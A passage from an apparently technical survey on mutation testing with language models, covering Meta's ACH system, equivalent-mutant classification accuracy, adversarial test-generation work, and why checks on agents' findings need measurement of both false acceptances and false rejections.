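Ordinary software then runs the test to confirm both results. ACH produced 9,095 mutants that existing tests did not detect. The model classified 4,660 as real changes, which led to 571 new tests. In trials with the messaging teams, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed but thought only 36 percent were related to privacy. Almost half of the 571 tests ran no new lines of code, so filtering by coverage would have discarded them.

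The model's judgements about equivalence were less reliable. When it called a mutant equivalent, it was right 79 percent of the time, but it recognised only 47 percent of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95 and 96 percent. For ACH, a missed equivalent mutant mostly wastes effort, because no test can pass on the original and fail on a program that behaves identically. Wrongly calling a real change equivalent is worse, because ACH then never writes a test for it.

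ACH also assumes that the original code is correct. If that code already has a privacy fault, a test that must pass on it may fail when someone fixes the fault. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes later work that looks for faults in new code shortly before release. A failing test may then mean that the programmer made a mistake or changed the behaviour on purpose. Automatic assessors sort these cases and reduce the amount people have to review by 70 percent.

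That saving alone is not evidence of accuracy, since an assessor that dismissed every failure would save 100 percent. The assessors' strong agreement with human judgements is better evidence. The paper also reports that the system has stopped severe bugs from reaching users.

Other researchers have tried to make mutants harder to detect. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) sets one agent to write tests and another to write mutants that escape them, and reports better results on real faults than earlier methods. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) shows the model the existing tests so it can target what they miss. The researchers run a larger collection of tests to decide whether an undetected mutant changes the program's behavior. A subtle change that those tests also miss would look equivalent, so the measurement depends on another imperfect check.

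### Why known flaws are not enough

Mutants and planted bugs measure what a check misses. A reviewer also needs to know how often a check accepts an artifact, and a low figure for one kind of error can hide a high figure for the other. Suppose an agent submits 100 findings, of which 20 are real flaws and 80 are artifacts. Four imaginary filters might treat them like this:

| Filter | Real flaws accepted | Artifacts accepted |
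|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 |
| Very strict | 4 | 0 |
| Moderate | 16 | 4 |

The filter that rejects everything has no false positives, and neither does the very strict one, which rejects 16 of the 20 real flaws. The moderate filter has more false positives but is far more useful. A test containing only real flaws has the opposite problem, because the filter that accepts everything would get a perfect score.

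Some of the evidence on checks for agents' findings doesn't cover both kinds of error, accepting a false finding and rejecting a real one. For example, nobody knows how many of the crashes that FalseCrashReducer rejected were real bugs. Chen's audit of success messages and Li and colleagues' test of EVIDENT measured both kinds.

Such collections take work to build. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues describe one from 2004 that took six months to assemble and contained just 14 memory errors. Each error came with a vulnerable program, a fixed program, and inputs that did and did not trigger it. Another group wrote 400 pairs of C functions, one sound and one faulty in each pair, but the functions were short and probably easier to analyse than real programs.

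Sound code is also an easier test than a convincing artifact. A check may correctly ignore a sound function that never crashes and still wrongly accept a crash like the one in LibRaw. To measure how often a check makes that mistake, an evaluator needs similar crashes whose causes are already known.

The mutation studies described here examine unit tests and fuzzers. None applies mutation testing to the checks on a red-team agent's findings, though such work may exist elsewhere.
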